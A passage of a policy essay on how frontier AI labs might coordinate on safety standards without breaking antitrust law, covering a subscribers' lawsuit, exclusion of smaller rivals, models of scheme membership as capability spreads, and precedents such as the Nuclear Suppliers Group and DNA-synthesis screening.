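Congress has considered a much narrower proposal, by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still negotiating that bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As described, the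 proposal would protect the cooperation that already carries the least antitrust risk, but it would not let labs agree to delay a model.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether existing law was enough. Most of those quoted opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance, and several favoured business-review letters. One thought any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to avoid a slippery slope. Another preferred government regulation because major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

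The sharpest disagreement was about whether safety can count in a slowdown's favour. One contributor objected that if existing law is said to handle such agreements, agencies will be invited to accept less competition in exchange for more safety. The Supreme Court's 1978 Professional Engineers decision arguably forbids this, and competition officials have no special ability to judge whether the exchange is worthwhile. The contributor still preferred guidance to a new law because agencies can change guidance more easily. But if the decision does forbid the exchange, Congress would have to act to remove the risk of a private lawsuit, because guidance can't.

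### The subscribers' lawsuit

One such lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (which the suit calls SpaceXAI) on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They argue that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three endorsed it, and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

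The subscribers oppose a private agreement among competitors. They accept that AI may be dangerous and don't mind if a lab slows down by itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement exists, and executives can publicly share an opinion without agreeing to act on it. Altman endorsed pacing, but the specific promise in his reply was to admit independent evaluators. The subscribers may also struggle to show any loss. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which consumers claimed that Google's default-search deals had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise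 have been available. AI subscribers would presumably need evidence that a better model would have reached them sooner.

A formal slowdown agreement could supply much of the missing evidence. It would prove that the labs had agreed, and if it delayed particular models, it would help show what customers had lost. The minimum participation clause that Brau and Carraro recommend would make the agreement more credible to the labs but also easier to attack in court, because each lab's restraint would explicitly depend on its rivals' signatures.

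### When a safety standard shuts out rivals

Even a lawful standard can be unfair to companies that didn't help write it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that in a speech two days later, he accepted that the risks were real but said solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. Gomez competes with the labs he criticises, so he has an interest in the outcome too, but the economic argument behind his objection doesn't depend on his motives.

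Suppose that complying with a standard costs any developer $2 million a year. A small developer with revenue of $10 million and a profit of $1.5 million would lose money and close. If half its business moved to a large lab that keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar as profit, the lab would gain $3 million, or $1 million after paying its own compliance costs, even if the standard made nobody safer. If five such rivals closed, the lab's net gain would be $13 million.

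The result depends on every firm paying the same amount to comply. If compliance cost 2 percent of revenue instead, the small developer would pay $200,000 and stay in business. Testing a model probably has a large fixed cost, because a thorough search for dangerous knowledge takes about as much work whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million.

A voluntary standard also needs outside pressure to hurt a rival, which could otherwise ignore it. Large customers might demand a certificate, or an insurer might refuse cover without one. A scheme needs such member-only benefits to attract firms, but making membership more rewarding also makes exclusion more harmful. AI developers have so far faced little penalty for staying outside voluntary schemes, so exclusion is more a danger for future schemes than a fault of existing ones.

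Companies that control certification can also use it to exclude rivals. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares AI safety rules to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. One of the Chamber's contributors warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

The Supreme Court has ruled on at least two examples. In the 1970s an executive at a leading maker of boiler safety devices helped run the committee that interpreted the engineering code for these devices. He used this position to get a letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's sales staff showed it to customers. In 1982 the Court held the engineering society that published the code liable, even though it had gained nothing. The second case involved makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring, who wanted to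 keep plastic pipes out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its 1980 meeting, where plastic lost by four votes. The Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could also apply to packing a vote in this way.

In both cases the abuse was hard to spot because the safety concern was real. A faulty boiler can explode, and burning plastic can give off poisonous fumes. AI labs could face suspicion of similar abuse if a new competitor's model kept failing a test they designed.

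Firms can also add requirements that have little to do with risk. A standard might demand a safety department of fifty people, which would exclude a careful company with thirty employees. A requirement that developers be able to switch off every copy of a model is harder to classify. It would exclude anyone who publishes model weights, which may be justified if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but would serve little purpose for a weak model that summarises documents. The American Conservative suspects that safety rules will protect closed developers from open models, which may become their strongest long-term competitors.

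The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* connects the waiver request to the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The theory is a good reason to examine the details of any rule the leading labs support. It can't show that a particular rule is useless, since a rule may both protect the public and benefit the firms that proposed it.

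### Safeguards for smaller developers

The simplest safeguard is to exempt developers whose models pose little risk. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would base a company's duties on what its systems can do. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the lightest requirements would apply to companies that only use other developers' tools.

Other thresholds depend on money. One Senate bill covers companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts if they, or the developer of a model they use, have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Spending is easier to measure than capability, but a spending threshold could miss a dangerous model built cheaply. A capability threshold would catch that model and impose the full cost on its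 small developer. The scheme could then help pay for the tests, as IATA helped poorer airlines qualify for its audit.

Open membership gives newcomers access to the standard and any benefits attached to it. But it also let the steel-pipe makers win their vote. An AI standards body could limit each company and its affiliates to one vote, or require consensus within each group of participants, as Mueller and Yoo suggest. Affiliates matter because AI companies own parts of one another. Microsoft, for example, owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI.

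Having outsiders write the standards answers Gomez more directly. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft bill that would authorise $100 million a year for a federal centre to write voluntary AI security guidelines and test models. Brookings suggests a closer partnership, modelled on the industry bodies that write rules for American stockbrokers and electricity companies under federal regulators' supervision. The partnership would also include civil society groups and reward companies that exceed the minimum, which would leave labs free to compete on safety.

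An outside author still needs information from the labs but must be independent of them. In the post Townhall reproduces, David Sacks, who told the labs to slow down without a waiver, argues that the evaluator METR is too closely connected to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but that may not satisfy a competitor whose model it fails. A panel drawn from several organisations would be less open to this complaint, and a rejected developer could ask for a second evaluator.

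Published criteria would let that developer check whether it was treated like everyone else. The scheme would have to keep some test questions secret, partly to stop developers from training their models on the answers. It could still publish the passing score, the evaluator's reasons and the share of applicants that failed. Those figures would also help expose a test that newcomers failed much more often than the founders did.

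### What wider membership changes

Adding members does not make an agreement to delay releasing models lawful. If forty developers promise to release nothing for three months, customers have even fewer alternatives than if four do. The engineering society that lost the 1978 case had tens of thousands of members.

Wider membership can help a great deal with common tests. Smaller developers can object to needlessly expensive requirements before they are adopted, and an open body with fair procedures has a better claim to legal protection. But the smaller developers need real influence over the result. If forty companies join and the four largest still choose the tests and the evaluators, the other thirty-six have only endorsed the founders' rules. A seat for Cohere would not satisfy Gomez either, because he wants the public and government to decide.

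A promoter of voluntary standards can therefore start by having the dominant labs share warnings, provided that other developers also receive the warnings they need. A more open body should handle test methods, and outsiders should set the passing score. Each lab should decide for itself when to train or release a model, unless Congress allows the labs to decide together.

The hardest problem is that a leading lab may refuse to slow down unless its closest rivals do too. Each lab can publish a policy and let evaluators confirm that the lab follows it, but none can be sure that the others will keep theirs. A law that imposed the same delay on every frontier developer would remove that doubt and the need for a private agreement, and companies are free to lobby together for such a law. But the delay would no longer be voluntary, and its fairness to smaller developers would depend on where Congress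 set the threshold.

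## How the strategy should change as capability spreads

Promoters can begin with the dominant labs and bring in other developers later. While only a few labs can build a dangerous model, an agreement among them covers nearly all the risk. As other developers reach the same capability, that agreement covers a shrinking share of the risk. By then the leaders have worked out the tests and safeguards, which newcomers can copy for much less than they cost to develop.

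This plan may fail because nothing makes the scheme widen when it should. Newcomers may see no reason to join, and founders who enjoy a member-only benefit may prefer to keep it to themselves, as Brau and Carraro found. A promoter who plans to widen the scheme later needs to know how and when the spread of capability will change firms' incentives.

### Ten equal firms

In the seven-firm model, full adoption was worth 100 to the industry, and each firm paid 15 times its market share to adopt. The three largest firms, which covered 75 percent of the market, adopted unprompted. If the same market later divides equally among ten firms, the HHI falls from 2,100 to 1,000, and any three firms cover only 30 percent.

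A firm that adopts the standard alone adds 10 to the industry's gain and keeps a tenth of that, or 1. Adopting costs the firm 1.5, so no firm does it alone.

| Firms that adopt | Coverage | Each adopter nets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 100% | 8.5 | – |

The minimum viable group is only two firms, so a promoter can easily find firms that would gain by acting together. Keeping them together is harder, because a member that leaves saves 1.5 and loses only 1, however many others belong. The promoter therefore has to give all ten equal firms a reason to stay, whereas in the market of seven unequal firms it had to win over only the four small ones. A member-only benefit slightly above 0.5 per firm would be enough. It would cost a little over 5 in total, compared with about 2 in the seven-firm market, and would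 raise the industry's gain from nothing to 85.

The change can be sudden. At these costs, a firm adopts alone only if it has more than 15 percent of the market. Six equal firms would all adopt, since each has 16.7 percent, but with seven, each has 14.3 percent and none would adopt. Real firms differ in their costs and don't know them this precisely, so a real scheme would probably weaken more gradually.

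A race makes the problem worse. The largest of the seven firms would slow down if its two closest rivals did too, because no other firm is close enough to overtake it. A firm with nine equal rivals would want most of them to slow down first.

### Two ways for capability to spread

Market shares help to predict which firms will join, but the danger depends on what each firm can build. More firms may reach the frontier, so that eight labs build the best models instead of four. Agreement then becomes harder, as in the ten-firm example. Alternatively, the same four labs may stay ahead while more firms reach the level the leaders had last year. The leaders' incentives then hardly change, but many more firms have a capability that only the leaders used to have.

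Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why more developers can reach a given capability without necessarily overtaking the leaders. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so developers get more performance for each dollar spent on computing power. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This progress has an *access effect*, which lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, which lets each developer build a better model on the same budget. The biggest spenders therefore reach a new capability first. Smaller companies and eventually individuals reach it later, when the leaders already have better models.

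The leaders' advantage shrinks mainly where better performance stops being useful. For instance, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to get further ahead. The advantage grows if the leaders raise their spending faster than others or keep their discoveries secret, and Pilz and colleagues saw both happening. Their model is conceptual and doesn't predict how fast the advantage will shrink or grow.

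They conclude that overseeing the largest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". The same reasoning supports a targeted scheme, though it too may work only for a time.

### Counting developers above a danger level

One careless developer may be enough to cause the gravest harms. Suppose, to use invented figures, that four labs can build a model that would help someone make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year. If two less careful firms then reach the same level, each with a 10 percent chance, the yearly chance of at least one disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 22 percent, assuming the six chances are independent.

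| Situation | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| Four careful labs | 3.9% |
| Four careful labs, each of which halves its risk | 2.0% |
| Four careful labs and two careless firms | 22.2% |
| The same six, after the four labs halve their risk | 20.6% |
| The same six, after one careless firm becomes as careful as the labs | 14.4% |

Before the newcomers arrive, the promoter can reduce the risk only by making the four labs' standard stricter. After they arrive, persuading one newcomer to meet the existing standard reduces the total risk several times as much as halving the risk at all four labs. The newcomers might together have only 4 percent of the market, so the scheme could cover 96 percent of sales and still miss most of the risk.

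A promoter worried about such harms should therefore count the developers whose models exceed a danger level, and how many of them are outside the scheme. These numbers will differ from one danger to another, since six firms might be able to build a model that is skilled at hacking when only two can build one with expert knowledge of virology.

The danger posed by a given capability can also change. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading labs could use their better models defensively, for example to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If that works, the same hacking capability becomes less dangerous over time, and fewer developers need watching. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for something a weaker model helped to design.

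### How long the leaders have a capability to themselves

Suppose that in January a member of a targeted scheme releases the first model that can break into a certain kind of network. AISI estimated in 2026 that followers were four to seven months behind in hacking, so an outsider's open-weight model could do the same between May and August. If the members take two months to agree on and install a safeguard, it covers every developer with this capability for two to five months. If they take six months, outsiders may have the capability before the safeguard is in place.

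Members therefore don't have time to negotiate separately about each capability. They need to agree in advance what each will do when a model passes a danger level. They may have somewhat more time than the example suggests, because a lab can discover a model's capabilities well before releasing it. But they lose whatever time they have if a member publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. Of all their promises, the White House signatories did worst at protecting weights, which a staged strategy depends on more than almost anything else.

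After the first developer outside the scheme catches up, others will follow. The cost of training the image classifier fell almost fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $27 million after one year, $7 million after two and $500,000 after four. If the cost fell tenfold a year, as Ball expects, it would be $10,000 after four. A scheme's promoter can negotiate with the few companies that would spend $27 million on such a model, and perhaps with the dozens that would spend $7 million, but no voluntary scheme will sign up everyone who has $500,000. On these numbers, a targeted scheme gains months and a broad one perhaps a few years. After that, the public has to rely on defences or on controls over something other than developers.

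### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Governments that export nuclear technology have tried something close to this staged strategy. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), US officials offered Kissinger, then secretary of state, a choice between a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states and a large public conference, and he chose the quiet meeting. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

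The group had only seven members, but its first terms were not strict. The United States favoured requiring buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, feared being seen as part of a "cartel" that kept other countries down. Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France, so Kissinger promised that the group would decide everything by consensus, and the first guidelines left out the inspection rule. An AI lab would have the same power over a targeted scheme if its close rivals wouldn't join without it.

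Eight more European governments had joined by 1977. The members still disagreed about inspections, and in 1978 they stopped meeting. Their guidelines stayed in place for the next 13 years, but the members had no regular forum for dealing with new problems. Britain, for example, had learned by 1976 that Pakistan was buying equipment the guidelines didn't cover, but arranging controls with other suppliers took several years.

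The group revived after a scare over Iraq, which came close to building a weapon before the 1991 Gulf War with the help of imported *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The members met in The Hague in March 1991 to discuss tightening controls and enlarging the group, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1991). In 1992 they adopted controls on dual-use goods and finally required full inspections. The group had 29 members by June 1993, according to a British file described in Nonpro Archive's *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023). It now has 48, according to its own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

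The standard became much stricter in the same few years that the group grew, which is evidence that widening a group doesn't always weaken its standard. The discovery of Iraq's programme made governments want both a larger group and a stricter standard, so the widening probably didn't cause the strictness.

India and Pakistan have applied to join the group but are still outside it because they haven't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But in 2008 the members agreed to let their companies supply India's civilian nuclear facilities under inspection, even though India had not opened all its facilities to inspectors. India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation, thus gained a large benefit without joining. Outsiders can also declare that they follow the guidelines, but neither the group nor its members verify this,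 according to the IAEA document.

The nuclear case is easier than AI for two reasons. The group's members are governments, which can turn the guidelines into law for every exporter on their territory, while an association of labs can't bind a rival. Enrichment plants also took years to build, so the group could lose 13 years and still have something to control. If AI developers waited for a scare before widening their association, the capability might already have spread.

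### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly sell someone the parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check their customers and the sequences they order. The consortium now has several times as many members, and has long estimated that they account for about 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis capacity.

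Government encouragement did more than any accident to spread screening. US officials issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and extended it in 2023 to much shorter sequences and to makers of benchtop machines that let laboratories print their own DNA. Under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen, which gave suppliers a strong reason to start. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, which left suppliers unsure what the government would require.

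As in the nuclear case, the written standard became more demanding as more companies came under it, but practice lagged behind. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, so the weakness extended well beyond a few careless outsiders.

Suppliers that don't screen can charge less or deliver sooner because they don't pay experts to examine suspicious orders. A malicious customer needs to find only one of them. Coverage of 80 percent of capacity would be excellent for a standard on, say, chemical waste, but it offers much less protection against a buyer looking for the other 20 percent.

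### A strict standard beside a basic one

A scheme can expand without weakening by keeping a strict standard for the leaders and adding a basic one for everyone else. Forestry has something similar. Environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, and an American industry association launched a more flexible label a year later.

Fischer and Lyon, in *Competing Environmental Labels*, model this kind of rivalry. An environmental group sets its standard to achieve the greatest total improvement, while an industry association sets its own to earn the greatest total profit. Customers pay more for cleaner products, and each firm picks the label that earns it the most, or none. The total improvement is the level that each label requires multiplied by the share of firms that adopt it. In an example where firms' costs are spread evenly over a range, the results are:

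| Labels on offer | From the strict label | From the lax label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict only | 9 × 15.6% = 1.40 | – | 1.40 |
| Lax only | – | 2.16 × 43.2% = 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Both | 9 × 8.4% = 0.76 | 1.53 × 42.3% = 0.65 | 1.40 |

Adding the lax label to the strict one triples participation, from about 16 to 51 percent of firms, but produces no overall improvement. Almost half the firms that had met the strict standard switch to the easier one, which cancels out the improvement at firms that had previously done nothing. The industry association also lowers its standard from 2.16 to 1.53 when it has a strict competitor.

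With other patterns of costs, the second label can help or do harm. In Fischer and Lyon's simulations, it tended to help when only a few firms could improve cheaply, because the strict label was too expensive for most of the others. It tended to do harm when firms' costs were similar or when most firms could improve cheaply, because the strict label alone would have attracted many of them. They suggest that competing labels may be useful in an industry's early years and merging them may be better later.

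AI may follow the same course. Few developers currently have the staff to search an AI model thoroughly for dangerous knowledge, so a basic standard could improve practice at many that would otherwise do nothing. As the tests become cheaper, the scheme could raise its basic requirements towards the strict ones. A single body running both tiers could also avoid the competition between sponsors that drives the model's results.

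But Fischer and Lyon add up improvements across firms, which makes sense for pollution but much less for a danger that one developer can cause. A developer above the danger level that chose the basic tier would be certified despite doing too little. The tier should therefore depend on what a model can do, and a follower whose model reaches the danger level should have to meet the strict standard, regardless of the developer's size.

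In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work by issue instead. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as their case study. Formal bodies such as ISO have good reputations and careful procedures, but they take 18 to 36 months to produce a standard, and OpenAI and several other advanced developers are largely absent from the process. Roberts and Ziosi want these bodies to handle "trailing-edge" issues, on which practice is well established. Faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" issues. A leading lab would follow both the formal standards and these specifications.

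Given the measured follower lag, other developers would have a new capability long before a formal committee finished writing a standard for it. Formal standards therefore suit procedures that change slowly, such as the rules for who can stop a release. A faster body should maintain the list of dangerous capabilities and the tests for them. Some interviewees also said that new participants slowed the work by reopening nearly settled questions, so a promoter should add members between rounds of drafting.

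### Conditions set by the suppliers of computing power

When there are too many developers to negotiate with, a standard's promoter can turn to the companies that supply their computing power. The five largest chip owners hold most of the world's AI computing power, and their share has grown even as trailing developers have caught up. If all five required customers to meet a safety standard, they could reach hundreds of developers that would never join a voluntary scheme.

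*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models after they are trained. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, though often not in a form reliable enough for regulation. For example, cloud companies could verify their customers' identities, keep records and cut off customers who break the rules. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. They are also much less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

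A supplier can spot a large training run more easily than a dangerous use, because training involves a few big customers while use involves many small requests. But watching only training runs would miss a growing part of the problem. In Ansari's illustration, a developer might match a model's capability with a hundredth of the training computation by letting its own model make many attempts at each task. Checking individual requests, however, intrudes on users' privacy.

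The suppliers have conflicts of interest too. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build their own models, so a developer they cut off would suspect them of getting rid of a competitor. If they agreed on whom to refuse, they would face the same antitrust constraints as the labs. But if each set its own terms, careless developers could move to the most lenient supplier. A legal duty that applied to every supplier would solve both problems, though a Chinese developer could still use a Chinese cloud.

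### Compulsory membership and law

The ten-firm example shows why a dispersed industry may need compulsion. All ten firms would be much better off in the scheme, but each would still leave it. Compulsory membership removes the need to pay them to stay.

*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes copying FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. A broker must belong to FINRA to trade. More than 3,000 member firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can change them. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the Commission has 60 days to reverse them.

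In Thomas's version, Congress would create a supervising agency and give the Frontier Model Forum legal powers. The Forum could fine labs that skipped required tests or suspend their models. Each member would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors. Because a statute would authorise the arrangement, labs could agree on common safety rules without breaking antitrust law, which a voluntary scheme can't guarantee. The Forum could also update its tests much faster than Congress or ISO could.

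Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, selected by measures such as computing power, revenue and research spending. That would work if more firms reached the frontier, but it could miss firms that reach last year's frontier cheaply. He also argues that compliance costs wouldn't protect incumbents, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars. This is plausible for a new frontier lab but not for a follower that spends $7 million to reach an older capability. To include such followers fairly, Congress would have to base membership on capability and help the smaller ones pay for tests.

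A dozen powerful members might also dominate their regulator more easily than 3,000 brokers can. Thomas accepts this risk and relies on independent directors, whistleblower protections and an agency willing to intervene.

Congress could instead put the rules directly into law, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. More small firms will cross that threshold as chips get cheaper, while better training methods will keep some dangerous models below it. Whatever the threshold, neither compulsory membership nor a national law can bind a developer that works abroad and lets anyone download its models. Binding that developer requires an agreement between governments, as controlling nuclear exports did.

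### When to widen

The founders of a targeted scheme could write the conditions for widening it into their first agreement, before they have an advantage to protect. Outsiders should be able to observe whether those conditions are met. The thresholds below are judgements, and a promoter might reasonably choose others.

| Sign that the scheme should widen | Suggested threshold | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
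| An outsider's model reaches a danger level | One developer | Met for hacking, if Claude Opus 4.6 counts as dangerous |
| Followers catch up before members can prepare | Follower lag no longer than the time members need for safeguards | Nearly met |
| Close competitors are outside the scheme | A quarter of the developers within ten ECI points of the top | Met: three of seven are outside the White House Accord |
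| Members relax their promises because of what competitors do | One public case | Arguably met by Anthropic's February 2026 policy |
| Newcomers can use the standard | Published tests and passing scores | Not met |

The first sign rests on AISI's finding that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Z.ai hasn't signed the Accord, and the labs have no common danger level to judge its model against. The evidence for the second sign is that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about four months, which is roughly the lower estimate of how far followers lag in hacking. The third sign depends on the margin used, because all four developers within five points of the top have signed.

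The last sign shows whether a scheme is ready to widen, while the others show whether it needs to. In late 2026, the need has come before the readiness. The Accord names no common test, and the government has kept its own framework for reviewing frontier models private, so a developer that wanted to follow the leaders' practices would struggle to find out what they are.

The most useful next step for the signatories would therefore be to publish a common test for hacking ability, with a passing score but without details that would help an attacker. They could then ask the non-signatories closest to them in capability to run it, starting with Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. Chinese developers have been more willing to sign commitments at home than abroad, so a Chinese industry body might persuade more of them to run the test than the American labs would.

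The test might also show how urgent the matter is. If followers took four to seven months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, they did so between August and November. Testing the newest open models would show whether this happened.
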